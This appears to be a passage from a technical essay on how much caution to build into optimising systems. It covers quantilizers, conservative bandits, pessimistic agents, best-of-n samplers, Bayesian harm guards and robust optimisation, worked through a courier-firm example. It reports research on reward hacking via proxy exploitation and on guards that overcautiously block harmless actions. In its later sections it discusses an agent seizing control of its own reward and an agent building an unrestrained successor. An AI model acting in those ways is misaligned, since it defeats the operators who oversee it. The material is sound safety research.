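The firm could cap the allowance at fifteen minutes without affecting the guarantee, but it would have to know roughly where the ford is. A much lower tolerance doesn't solve the problem either. The bound allows αT + 21 losses over T decisions, so even α = 0.0001 permits up to 22 catastrophes in 10,000 decisions. With α = 0 the rule never loosens, so a system that starts at the strictest setting stays there.

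Lekeufack and colleagues' robot experiment shows that a system can meet an average target and still fail badly. A simulated robot had to cross a busy area among pedestrians whose movements were recorded from real people, and the rule adjusted how strongly the robot avoided them. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. With a step size of 50, the robot averaged 3.3 metres but collided with someone. With step sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000 it had no collisions, though this was a single scene. A robot that ignored people averaged 4.1 metres and also had a collision.

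A conservative bandit is less likely to keep returning to the ford, because it learns from each trial that the option is bad. But its constraint allows a fall off the cliff whenever earlier rounds have built up enough surplus to cover the loss. Suppose the trusted policy earns 10 a round in World C of the three-world table. With α = 0.1, the bandit must then average at least 9 a round. Level 1 earns 12, which is 3 above that minimum, and level 2 earns −10, which is 19 below it. Seven rounds at level 1 therefore build up enough surplus to allow one round at level 2.

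The learner may also try a bad level before it has earned enough reward to cover the loss. Wu and colleagues assume that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, which limits the loss from a bad trial. If the designer in World C wrongly assumes that no level earns less than 0, she will think that three rounds at level 1 have earned enough to cover a trial of level 2. The trial leaves her 10 below the limit.

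Most of these guarantees cover expected rewards, so bad luck can still push actual rewards below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) uses a stricter constraint on the rewards the learner actually receives, motivated by uses in health care and investment. *SHPRR* (2026) also limits the actual shortfall, but good results still add to the budget and can offset later losses.

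Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, do not allow banking, because every round has to reach at least 1 − α of the trusted policy's expected reward. Their learner explores by adding a little random variation to the trusted action. They can show that this is safe only because they assume that expected reward is linear in the action's features, which rules out a cliff, where a small change in the action causes a large drop in reward.

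If a loss is irreversible, the average may not be well defined. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) argues that when a failure ends the process, payoffs over time can't be totaled without making up values for the period after the end. Tightening the setting for the next decision also doesn't undo such a loss. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and suggest combining it with checks on individual actions.

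## Choosing from a worst-case guarantee when the curve cannot be measured

The courier firm learns about the ford by losing vans there. A designer who can't see true results, or can't risk even one bad one, can still run the system offline and record its proxy scores. If she also knows roughly how much harm the trusted policy does that the proxy misses, she can calculate a guaranteed minimum for average true performance at each setting. She then picks the setting with the highest minimum.

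The true curve can have any number of peaks and dips above that level, and she gives up on finding them. In return, she gets a curve she can calculate in full before deploying anything.

### The quantilizer guarantee

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted policy's actions. If the trusted policy takes an action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q.

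Let c(a) be the hidden loss of an action, meaning the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and suppose for now that this is never negative. Let k be the average hidden loss of the trusted policy. Then

average hidden loss of the quantilizer ≤ sum of (D(a)/q) × c(a) = k/q

so

true performance ≥ average proxy score of the top fraction q − k/q

The derivation doesn't use any information about which actions carry the loss, so the bound holds in every possible world with the same k.

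Suppose the courier firm's dispatchers have drawn up 1,000 delivery plans, which the firm trusts and uses equally often. The app scores the plans by predicted saving, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One of the plans gets a van stuck, which costs 5 on the same scale, but the scores leave this cost out. Averaged over all 1,000 plans, the cost is 0.005, which is k. If the app picks at random from the top 100 plans, the average score is 0.95. At worst, the plan that gets a van stuck is one of those 100, which lowers the average by 5/100, or 0.05. The firm can therefore count on an average of at least 0.90.

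With scores spread like this, the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k). For k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1. The table shows the guarantee for each q at three values of k.

| q | k = 0.0005 | k = 0.005 | k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.450 |
| 0.3 | 0.848 | 0.833 | 0.683 |
| 0.1 | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| 0.03 | 0.968 | 0.818 | −0.682 |
| 0.01 | 0.945 | 0.495 | −4.005 |

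If the firm believes that k is 0.005 but it is really 0.05, its choice of q = 0.1 guarantees only 0.45, which is no better than imitation. With the right k, it could have guaranteed about 0.68. Overestimating k lowers the guarantee much less. If k is really 0.0005, the same choice guarantees 0.945 instead of 0.968. A designer who is unsure of k should therefore guess high.

The highest guarantee is also easy to find, because the guarantee has a single peak however the proxy scores are spread. Dropping the lowest-scoring plan raises the guarantee as long as that plan's score is below the current guarantee. After that, dropping more plans only lowers it. The designer can therefore start at the strict end and stop when the guarantee first falls. Stopping at the first fall would be unsafe on a true performance curve. In the example, she stops when the lowest remaining score and the guarantee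 are both about 0.90.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose another rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted policy does. In a world where that action carries all the hidden loss, the rule's average loss is more than k/q. So a rule that keeps average loss within k/q in every world can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted policy does. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score possible under that cap by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows. This is Taylor's second result, which MIRI summarises by saying that a quantilizer is optimal among strategies with the same limit on loss.

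The argument also counts against a common alternative, maximising a weighted sum of the proxy score and similarity to the demonstrations. Carey points out that a system following this rule can end up taking the same action every time. If the trusted policy takes that action one time in a million, the rule makes it a million times as likely, and with k = 0.005 the hidden loss could be as high as 5,000. If the trusted policy never takes the action, the hidden loss has no limit.

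True performance may be far above the guarantee. If the plan that traps the van has a low score, the app could pick from the top ten plans and achieve 0.995, although the guarantee is only 0.495. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the same point about limits on proxy error that widen as a policy moves away from its starting point. These limits can widen even when the reachable policies avoid the regions where the errors are.

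### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

The derivation assumed that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey drops that assumption and requires only that the hidden part of the goal averages at least −k under the trusted policy. The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

| Hidden part of the goal | Strategy with the best guarantee | What it guarantees |
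|---|---|---|
| Never above c, but can be very bad | Quantilizer | Average proxy score of the top fraction q − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c, but can be very good | Full optimisation or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy score − c, or average proxy score − k |
| No limit either way | Imitation | Average proxy score − k |

In the first row, hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can mask larger hidden losses. For example, most of the dispatchers' plans might leave drivers time to help customers, a benefit worth up to 0.1 that the app doesn't count. With c = 0.1, the guarantee at q = 0.1 drops from 0.90 to zero, and the best q is about 0.46, which guarantees 0.64.

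In the second row, a quantilizer between the two extremes is never the best choice. In the worst case, the actions the quantilizer is most likely to choose carry the full loss of c, while other actions have hidden benefits that keep the trusted policy's average looking fine. With c = 0.2, full optimisation guarantees 0.8 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 0.75. With c = 0.7, full optimisation guarantees 0.3, the quantilizer 0.25 and imitation 0.495.

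If neither losses nor benefits are limited, an action that the new policy takes more often than the trusted one could cause a huge loss, and an action it takes less often could bring a huge benefit. These could cancel out under the trusted policy but leave a large net loss under the new one.

The third case seems to suit a system with wide freedom to act, since its actions can have large unforeseen effects, both good and bad. The first case suits narrow tasks in which anything the proxy misses can only do harm. Carey's pinball task is an example, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation there, so the method with the best guarantee doesn't always perform best.

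### How quantilizers fail

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described how a quantilizer can fail because it is too strict, too loose, or has a hopeless proxy. A different set of 1,000 plans can illustrate all three failures. Suppose 900 plans are mediocre and score 0.2, and 95 are good and score 0.8. The last five score 1, but each has a hidden loss of 2, so its true value is −1.

| Plans kept | True average |
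|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.25 |
| Top 500 | 0.30 |
| Top 100 | 0.71 |
| Top 5 | −1.00 |

At 500, the good plans are lost among the mediocre ones, and at five, only harmful plans are left. The guarantee for k = 0.01 equals the true average in every row because all the hidden loss is at the very top of the ranking. The worst case behind the formula is therefore realistic, since it happens when the best scores come from exploiting the proxy.

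If the 95 good plans were harmful too, no value of q would help, because the system could get a high score only by doing harm. The firm should then stay with its dispatchers' plans or do nothing. Taylor's later version of the argument includes the option of doing nothing, so the system acts only if its guarantee is above zero.

Armstrong also considered keeping every action that scores close to the maximum, instead of a fixed share of actions. This avoids mediocre plans but makes choosing a harmful one more likely. In the example, keeping plans that score within 10 per cent of the maximum would leave only the five harmful ones.

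He suggests changing the task. The designer caps the goal at something modest, such as one paperclip, and leaves simple tools for making it nearby. There is then a safe way to get a top score, and probably many similar ones. The designer has to rely on human judgement that such a plan exists, but people are fairly good at judging whether someone could make a paperclip with the tools at hand.

Repeated decisions cause a different kind of failure. A system that picks from the top eighth of actions twice can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. If losses add up from one decision to the next, the total is still at most eight times the trusted policy's, but Taylor gives an example in which they don't. A trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted policy does each half the time. Another computer records the trades as ones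 and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. The system makes no single trade more than twice as likely as the trusted policy does, yet together the trades could form a dangerous program that random trading would almost certainly never produce.

A quantilizer can avoid this by ranking whole sequences of actions, but it then has to search a far larger set.

MIRI's summary mentions one more weakness, which arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose each trusted action has remote effects worth either +100 or −100, with equal probability. These effects average zero, but the quantilizer could select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones that offset them. The limit on hidden loss therefore counts only the losses, which average 50 across all trusted actions, and at q = 0.1 the limit is 500.

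### Setting q from the measured error of the proxy

In 2017, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* listed as an open question whether a quantilizing agent could set its own threshold instead of getting it from the designer. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, later proposed calculating q from a *generalisation bound*, an upper limit for a model's average error on new examples from the same source as its training data.

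In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

1. Find the true value of a random sample of trusted actions that played no part in building the proxy.
2. Measure the proxy's average error on them and add a margin for luck. Use the result as k.
3. Choose the q with the best guarantee for that k.

The designer still needs true results, but only for trusted behaviour. Unlike Kosoy's stepwise calibration, this method doesn't require her to try any looser setting.

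The margin for luck in sampling can be much larger than the average error measured. Suppose the errors lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.005 in the sample. With a sample of 1,000 actions, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.039 for 95 per cent confidence, so k is about 0.044. In the courier example, the best q is then 0.30, with a guarantee of 0.70. With 100,000 actions, k is about 0.009, the best q is 0.13 and the guarantee is 0.87.

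Theoretical bounds that use no held-out data can be just as loose. Gillen cites one for a system that reads handwritten digits. It guarantees an error rate of at most about 16 per cent, while the true rate is estimated at 1.8 per cent.

In Gillen's full version, the proxy gives a range of plausible values for each policy instead of a single score. The generalisation bound limits how implausible the true values are on average, and the system chooses the policy with the best worst case across all the goals consistent with that limit. The result can also leave out policies at the very top of the ranking if their estimated values are too uncertain, so it isn't always a quantilizer. With a plain limit on average error, it always is, as Taylor had already proved.

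One objection from readers of the proposal was that almost any way of restraining a system is optimal against some set of worst cases, so optimality alone is a weak reason to choose one. Gillen agreed, but argued that the proposal's set is the right one, since it protects against choosing actions because of errors in their scores, and since the designer can measure the limit instead of guessing it. This defence is fair when ordinary errors are the main worry, but weaker for rare disasters, which a sample may not contain.

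Another reader returned to the problem that a long plan can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Gillen's answer is to choose each step in light of the earlier ones, so that the cap applies to the whole plan. The reader doubted that designers could often break plans into steps precisely enough for this to work.

A third objection was that the plan with the highest human rating may be one that deceives the raters or tampers with the ratings. Gillen's system doesn't update its beliefs about the goal while it is in use, so it can't become increasingly certain of a mistaken goal. But if people overrate a harmful action in the original sample, the measured error won't include that harm.

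Gillen also accepts that a quantilizer might build a successor that maximises the proxy without restraint, and suggests adding Turner's penalty on gaining power. According to MIRI's summary, though, a quantilizer is unlikely to hand decisions to a maximiser if the trusted policy almost never does.

### Using correlation instead of average error

A designer can also describe the proxy's quality by its correlation r with the true reward under the trusted policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case among all true rewards with that correlation:

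true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

As before, gains are in standard deviations and χ² measures drift from the trusted policy. The three hypothetical systems had guarantees of 0.5, 0.375 and −0.125 under the earlier formula, and have guarantees of 0.80, 0.41 and −0.12 under this one. The ranking is the same, but the most cautious system's guarantee is much higher.

The formula applies only if the system never takes an action that the trusted policy never takes. Its result also depends heavily on r. Lowering r from 0.8 to 0.5 changes the second system's guarantee from a gain of 0.41 to a loss of 0.40. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values for each task and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, choosing r = 0.3 for traffic control and r = 0.9 for insulin dosing. This avoids using the true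 reward, but a better worst case under an assumed r doesn't show that the assumption is correct.

### Samplers built not to decline with more search

In best-of-n sampling, n controls both how much the system searches and how far it departs from the original model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is a problem and how to separate the two.

Let ε be the proxy's typical error on the model's ordinary answers, measured as the square root of the average squared error. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it can multiply the average squared error by at most n. The average error on the chosen answer is therefore at most √n × ε. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.5 at n = 100. A larger n also makes the batch more likely to contain a good answer. True quality can rise with n while this benefit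 outweighs the added proxy error, and fall once it no longer does.

Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow at about this rate. They also prove that even the best n can leave a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method would leave one proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 would leave a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001. The designer may also be unable to tell where the decline begins, particularly since that point can differ between prompts.

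Their alternative gives each answer a weight:

weight = the larger of 0 and (proxy score − λ)/β

The sampler picks each answer with probability equal to its original probability times its weight. The conservatism setting is β, and a larger β is stricter. The sampler estimates λ from a batch of n answers so that the average weight is one. It then goes through the answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts.

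If proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.005, then λ is 0.9. Answers that score below 0.9 get no weight, and above that the weight rises linearly to 20 at a score of 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same cut-off but gives every answer above it a weight of 10. Unlike in best-of-n, the largest weight in both cases does not depend on how many answers the system draws.

Because of this cap, the sampler has a guarantee that doesn't get worse as n grows. Up to a constant factor, its shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most

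√C × ε + βC + ε²/β

for all large enough n. C is larger when the comparison policy relies on answers that the original model rarely gives. The second term is the cost of caution and the third is the cost of proxy errors. They balance at β = ε/√C, which gives a shortfall of the best possible order.

Huang and colleagues note that performance can still decline as n grows if the sampler starts out better than its guarantee, though it can't fall below the guaranteed level. Choosing β well also requires knowing C and ε. With C = 4 and ε = 0.02, the best β is 0.01 and the third term is 0.04. If ε is really 0.1 and β stays at 0.01, the third term is 1, which is no guarantee when performance is measured from 0 to 1.

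They tested the sampler on school mathematics, harder mathematics and a general knowledge test, using a small language model and four reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6 per cent compared with the original model, while the pessimistic sampler raised it by 0.9 per cent. The sampler had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of test and reward model, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison favoured the sampler, because best-of-n used a fixed n while the sampler used the best β for each combination, which a designer couldn't have picked without true scores.

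Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure performance by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge with the true preferences favours the chosen answer over an ordinary one. By that measure, no method can do much better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The win rate still falls when n is too large, so they propose drawing n answers and returning a random one from the top 1/M of them.

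This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With M = 10, the system picks from the top 100 of 1,000 answers, or the top 1,000 of 10,000. Drawing more answers only makes the cut-off more accurate. The guarantee includes a term M × ε, where ε is now the rate at which the proxy misranks two ordinary answers. This term has the same role as k/q in Taylor's bound. Someone still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n doesn't matter.

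The two papers differ mainly in what they measure. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally, as one loss each. That suits a chatbot whose answers are a matter of taste, but a designer who must meet a minimum safety level needs to know how bad the bad answers are. Huang and colleagues' measure, average true quality, suits that designer better.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves a similar ceiling for another sampler. If proxy errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the sampler's setting, σ, is 1, the average overrating of the chosen answer levels off at 0.25 as n grows, whereas under best-of-n it grows without limit.

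### The hidden loss and the trusted distribution

All these guarantees depend on the proxy's errors under trusted behaviour, and the rarest errors are the hardest to measure. Suppose one in a million of the dispatchers' plans would cause a disaster with a loss of 10,000. This adds 0.01 to k, twice as much as the stuck vans add, and at q = 0.1 it lowers the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.80. A check of 1,000 plans would almost certainly miss such a plan, and the margin for luck doesn't cover it, because that margin holds only if no error is larger than 1.

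A safer trusted distribution also raises the guarantee. In the courier example, the best guarantee is 1 − √(2k), so reducing k to a quarter of its value halves the shortfall from a perfect score. The firm could lower k by having experienced drivers remove risky plans before the app ranks the rest. But if they also remove unusual plans that happen to be excellent, the top scores fall and the firm loses some of the gain.

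Sometimes the designer has several candidates for the trusted distribution and doesn't know which are safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method for combining several models so that the risk is comparable to that of the safest few. The method draws an output from a randomly chosen model, then accepts or rejects it according to the lowest probabilities the models give it. An output that is common in one model and almost impossible in the others will usually be rejected. After a set number of rejections, the system declines to answer. The designer must still judge how many of the models are safe, and the system will often decline to answer if the safe ones have little in common.

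## Choosing how many possible worlds to guard against

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on one number, the trusted policy's hidden loss, and holds in every world where that number is correct. A designer who knows more may be able to list the possible worlds and rank them by probability. She can then pick the level of caution with the best worst case across the worlds on her list. She can make this choice more conservative by including more worlds.

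Suppose that, in the three-world table, she gives World A a probability of 70 per cent, World B 25 per cent and World C 5 per cent, and adds them to her list in that order.

| Worlds on the list | Level chosen | Guaranteed gain | Gain if A is true | Gain if B is true | Gain if C is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 5 | −2 | −20 |
| A and B | 2 or 4 | 3 | 4 or 3 | 3 or 6 | −20 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

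The guarantee can never rise as the list grows, because adding a world can only lower a level's worst result or leave it unchanged. True performance can rise or fall. If World B is true, performance rises from −2 to 3 or 6 and then drops to 0. If World C is true, it stays at −20 until the last world is added.

Adding worlds can help even when the true one is already on the list. Suppose World B is true and the designer breaks the tie between levels 2 and 4 by picking level 2. If she added a fourth world, in which the gain is only 1 at level 2 and 3 at level 4, she would choose level 4 instead, and her true gain would rise from 3 to 6.

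No list of worlds has a higher guarantee than the shortest one, so a designer can't choose how many worlds to include by looking for the highest guarantee, as she can when choosing a quantilizer's q. She needs some other way to decide when to stop adding worlds.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent stops adding world-models to its list once their combined probability exceeds β. With the beliefs above, the agent keeps only World A at β = 0.6, A and B at 0.9, and all three at 0.95. It updates its beliefs, and therefore the list, after every step.

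An agent like this rarely tries anything new, so it learns from a mentor. Before each action, it randomly samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If that amount exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst case is zero, the lowest possible reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

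Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as a van's first trip through the ford. The probability that the agent never causes such an event before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the probability that the agent gave the true world at the start. The other constant, c, comes from the main idea of the proof, which is that the agent also considers a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens and then never gives reward again. Both worlds produce the same evidence before the event, so the twin stays c times as probable as the true world. If β is high enough to keep the twin on the list, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then either finds a better plan or defers to the mentor.

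The designer can leave the event undefined if she has an upper limit on the computation needed to recognise it and the agent's set of world-models is broad enough to include the twin.

### How large β has to be

Suppose the true world starts with a probability of one in 1,000, and the twin is a hundredth as probable. At β = 0.95, the formula gives a large negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The designer needs a β of at least 0.9999995 for 95 per cent confidence.

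She can't calculate this in practice, because looking up w requires knowing which world is true. Cohen and Hutter answer that w is less of a problem than it seems, because the agent's belief in the true world may become quite large if the mentor acts for a long time before the agent takes over. With w = 0.5, a β of 0.99975 would be enough. But watching the mentor for longer doesn't change c, since the twin fits the mentor's record exactly as well as the true world does. In a forum post about the design, Cohen adds that more complex events need a higher β.

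Cohen also says there that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism known to be safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that impact penalties face a similar criticism. He doubted that a method ignoring what people value can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. He noted that the agent might always defer to its mentor at a safe β. He still thought the idea was valuable, because avoiding drastic actions in new situations would prevent the worst outcomes.

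Cohen thinks that a much lower β could prevent one important failure, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about its reward: it depends on how satisfied the agent's operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that believed only the second might take over the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considered both would expect a low reward for taking over the keyboard, because of the first hypothesis. It would do better to satisfy the operators, who would then press the right keys. The paper presents this as an informal argument and advises readers to demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

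Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could outperform people. It could exploit any pattern that the evidence makes more than 99 per cent certain, and they suspect that people miss such patterns very often. However, they assume that performance has no large sudden drops as pessimism increases. The designer in the three-world example faces such a drop. If World A or B is true, she gains at least 3 with β just below 0.95, but nothing at 0.95.

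Raising β doesn't turn the agent into a copy of its mentor either. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, even though heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. At every β below 1, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. That is an improvement here, but it means a very high β differs from the strict end.

### One very large loss instead of a list

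Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a simpler agent. It maximises its expected reward across all its world-models, without picking out the worst. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs also allow for a reward of −L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, a new scheme can raise its reward only slightly but might lower it a great deal. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, which is certain to happen if the agent gives at least a 2/(L + 1) chance to receiving −L from then on. With L = 999, that is a chance of one in 500. A larger L makes the rule stricter, because a smaller chance is then enough to bring in the mentor.

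The agent never causes an event before a mentor does if

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Unlike the earlier theorem, this one doesn't depend on how complex the true world is. But each extra bit of K doubles the required L. A designer who could write the program could forbid the event directly, so in practice she has to guess K.

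Ebtekar and Cohen also put a limit on the cost of caution. The expected number of steps at which low confidence hands control to a mentor is at most

L/(1 − γ) × log(1/w)

The logarithm is natural, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. With γ = 0.99, w = 0.001 and L = 999, the limit is about 690,000 steps. Raising L to a million raises the limit to about 690 million. The true number may be far lower. Cohen and Hutter had shown only that deferring eventually fades, and they gave no limit on how long that takes.

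Neither agent can tell a good surprise from a bad one. The handcuffed agent may be unable to reach a goal that requires better performance than any mentor can achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if somebody can verify their safety. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor. The agent's calculations are uncomputable, so nobody can run it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to show whether any L is both safe and useful.

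### A bound on the probability of harm

A system can also use the worst case to screen actions one at a time. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. The highest risk any member predicts is therefore at least as high as the true risk.

Suppose an action's chance of causing harm is 1 per cent in World A, 2 per cent in World B and 90 per cent in World C. The average, weighted by the designer's beliefs, is 5.7 per cent, so a guard with a limit of 10 per cent would allow the action. A guard with the same limit that used the highest of the three figures would block it. If the designer left out World C, the highest figure would be 2 per cent and the second guard would also allow the action.

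Bengio and colleagues rank theories by their current probability. They keep a theory if it makes up at least a fraction θ of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. (They call this fraction α, but α is already the risk tolerance here.) A smaller θ is more cautious because it keeps more theories. World C makes up 5 per cent of the combined probability for its rank, so θ = 0.05 keeps it and θ = 0.1 drops it.

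They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst case on the list is never below the true risk, for any action at any time, provided that

θ < δ × (initial probability of the true theory)

The factor δ allows for evidence that happens to make the true theory look less likely. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If World C is true and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence, θ must be below 0.0025. Since she doesn't know which world is true, she has to use the lowest initial probability of any world she wants protection in. If she gives a world a one-in-a-billion chance, θ must be below one in 20 billion to protect her there.

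Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a simulated game with ten options. An option's average reward was the number of features it shared with a hidden pattern, and all 1,024 possible patterns were equally likely at the start. If a reward was too high, an explosion ended the game, so the options with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted up to 25 turns.

For 95 per cent confidence in this game, the theorem requires θ to be below about 0.00005. With θ close to zero, the guard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising θ increased both. When the guard allowed a 10 per cent risk on each action, the reward eventually fell again as θ rose, because explosions ended so many games early. Even a guard given the hidden pattern did badly at that limit, since 25 actions with a 10 per cent risk each have a 93 per cent chance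 of causing at least one explosion.

With a large θ, the list's worst-case estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of these successes came from fairly safe actions. For actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low, which a designer would miss by checking only the overall success rate.

The bound also doesn't limit how much the guard can overestimate a risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. They list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor's demonstrations might reduce it.

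### Set size in robust optimisation

Planners in business and engineering face the same choice. In robust optimisation, they pick the decision with the best worst-case result over an *uncertainty set*, a range of possible outcomes around a forecast. With a larger set, the decision must guard against more outcomes. Grid operators use the method to prepare for swings in demand, and fund managers use it to allow for uncertain returns.

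Suppose the courier firm is deciding how long before a delivery slot a van should leave. It forecasts a trip of 60 minutes. Of its last 100 trips, 20 took 50 minutes, 50 took 60, 20 took 70 and 10 took 100. Each minute late costs 3 and each minute of waiting costs 1. If the set of travel times it guards against runs from r minutes below the forecast to r minutes above it, leaving 60 + r/2 minutes ahead gives the lowest worst-case cost. The regret is the extra cost compared with knowing the travel time in advance.

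| Radius r | Minutes ahead | Trips outside the set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50% | 20 |
| 10 | 65 | 10% | 19 |
| 20 | 70 | 10% | 18 |
| 40 | 80 | 0% | 24 |

Planners often choose a coverage level, such as 95 per cent, and then find the radius that achieves it. They may assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve, take the 95th percentile of past errors, or use conformal prediction, which sets the radius from calibration data without assuming a particular distribution. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) also sets the radius to reach a chosen coverage on new data. The courier firm needs a radius of 40 to cover 95 per cent of trips, and its regret at that radius is a third higher than at a radius of 20.

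Two sets with the same coverage can also lead to decisions of very different quality. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) compares eleven methods that all covered about 90 per cent of outcomes, and the highest average regret was about twice the lowest. In two simulated scenarios in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2021), ignoring uncertainty gave better worst-case results than any of the robust methods, so a robust decision does not always do better when things go badly.

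Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, let the planner see the trade-off before she picks a radius. For each radius, they work out the robust decision and measure two losses on n calibration examples: whether the outcome fell outside the set, and the regret. They then estimate each risk as

(n × average loss + B)/(n + 1)

where B is the largest possible loss. This is the same allowance for the next case as in the standard rule for conformal risk control. If the courier firm's regret can't exceed 120, its estimates at a radius of 20 are a regret of 19.0 and a miss rate of 10.9 per cent. To avoid selection bias, Zhou and Zhu split the data, choose the radius on one part and estimate its risks again on the other.

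The tests covered four simulated problems, including stock ordering and route planning. Three conventional ways of reaching 95 per cent coverage missed few outcomes but had high regret. For a given preference between the risk of missing outcomes and the risk of high regret, the new method picked a set size close to the best one.

To show that every set size trades miss rate against average regret, Zhou and Zhu assume that a smaller set never raises the average regret. The assumption fails in the courier firm's table, where regret is higher at a radius of 0 than at 20. Zhou and Zhu also give a counterexample, in which the outcome is +1 nine times in ten but the smaller set contains only −1. Adding +1 to the set cuts the miss rate from 90 per cent to zero and the average regret from about 3.8 to 1.0. The estimates are still valid without the assumption, but the planner has to compare all the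 sizes and discard any that have both a higher miss rate and a higher average regret than another.

The method also needs a value for B, the upper bound on regret. If a flooded ford could cost the firm 10,000, every regret estimate in the example would rise by about 98. Zhou and Zhu set B to the largest regret seen in their simulations, so the guarantee might not hold if a rarer and larger loss were possible. They say the method's main limitation is that it needs such a bound.

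*Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026) argues that a planner can't easily tell what a radius means for the quality of her decisions. It builds the set from regret instead, so she can choose a coverage level and see how much regret she has to tolerate at that level.

### When the true world is not on the list

In robust optimisation, a designer can use calibration data to count how often outcomes fall outside the uncertainty set. She can't make a similar count for a list of possible worlds, because there is only one true world. If the true world isn't on her list, she is protected only when some world on the list is at least as bad for her chosen policy.

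Evidence can remove that protection too. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that considers two wrong theories about a coin. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an action does harm, and the system's theories put the risk at 30 and 70 per cent, with equal initial probability. The worst case, 70 per cent, is safely above the true risk of 50 per cent. But after six more harmless results than harmful ones, the second theory's probability drops below 1 per cent. With θ = 0.01, the system removes that theory from the list and puts the risk at 30 per cent. A fair coin is certain to produce such an imbalance eventually. The system's beliefs never settle, and it keeps switching between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

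Cohen and Hutter start with a very broad set of world-models, such as every one that a computer program can describe. The true world is then very likely to be in the set, but its initial probability may be tiny. In Ebtekar and Cohen's version, each extra bit in a world's description halves its probability, so a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe starts at about 10⁻³⁰¹. To be sure of keeping such a world, Bengio and colleagues' guard would need an even smaller θ, and a list that long would probably include some world that rules out almost any action.

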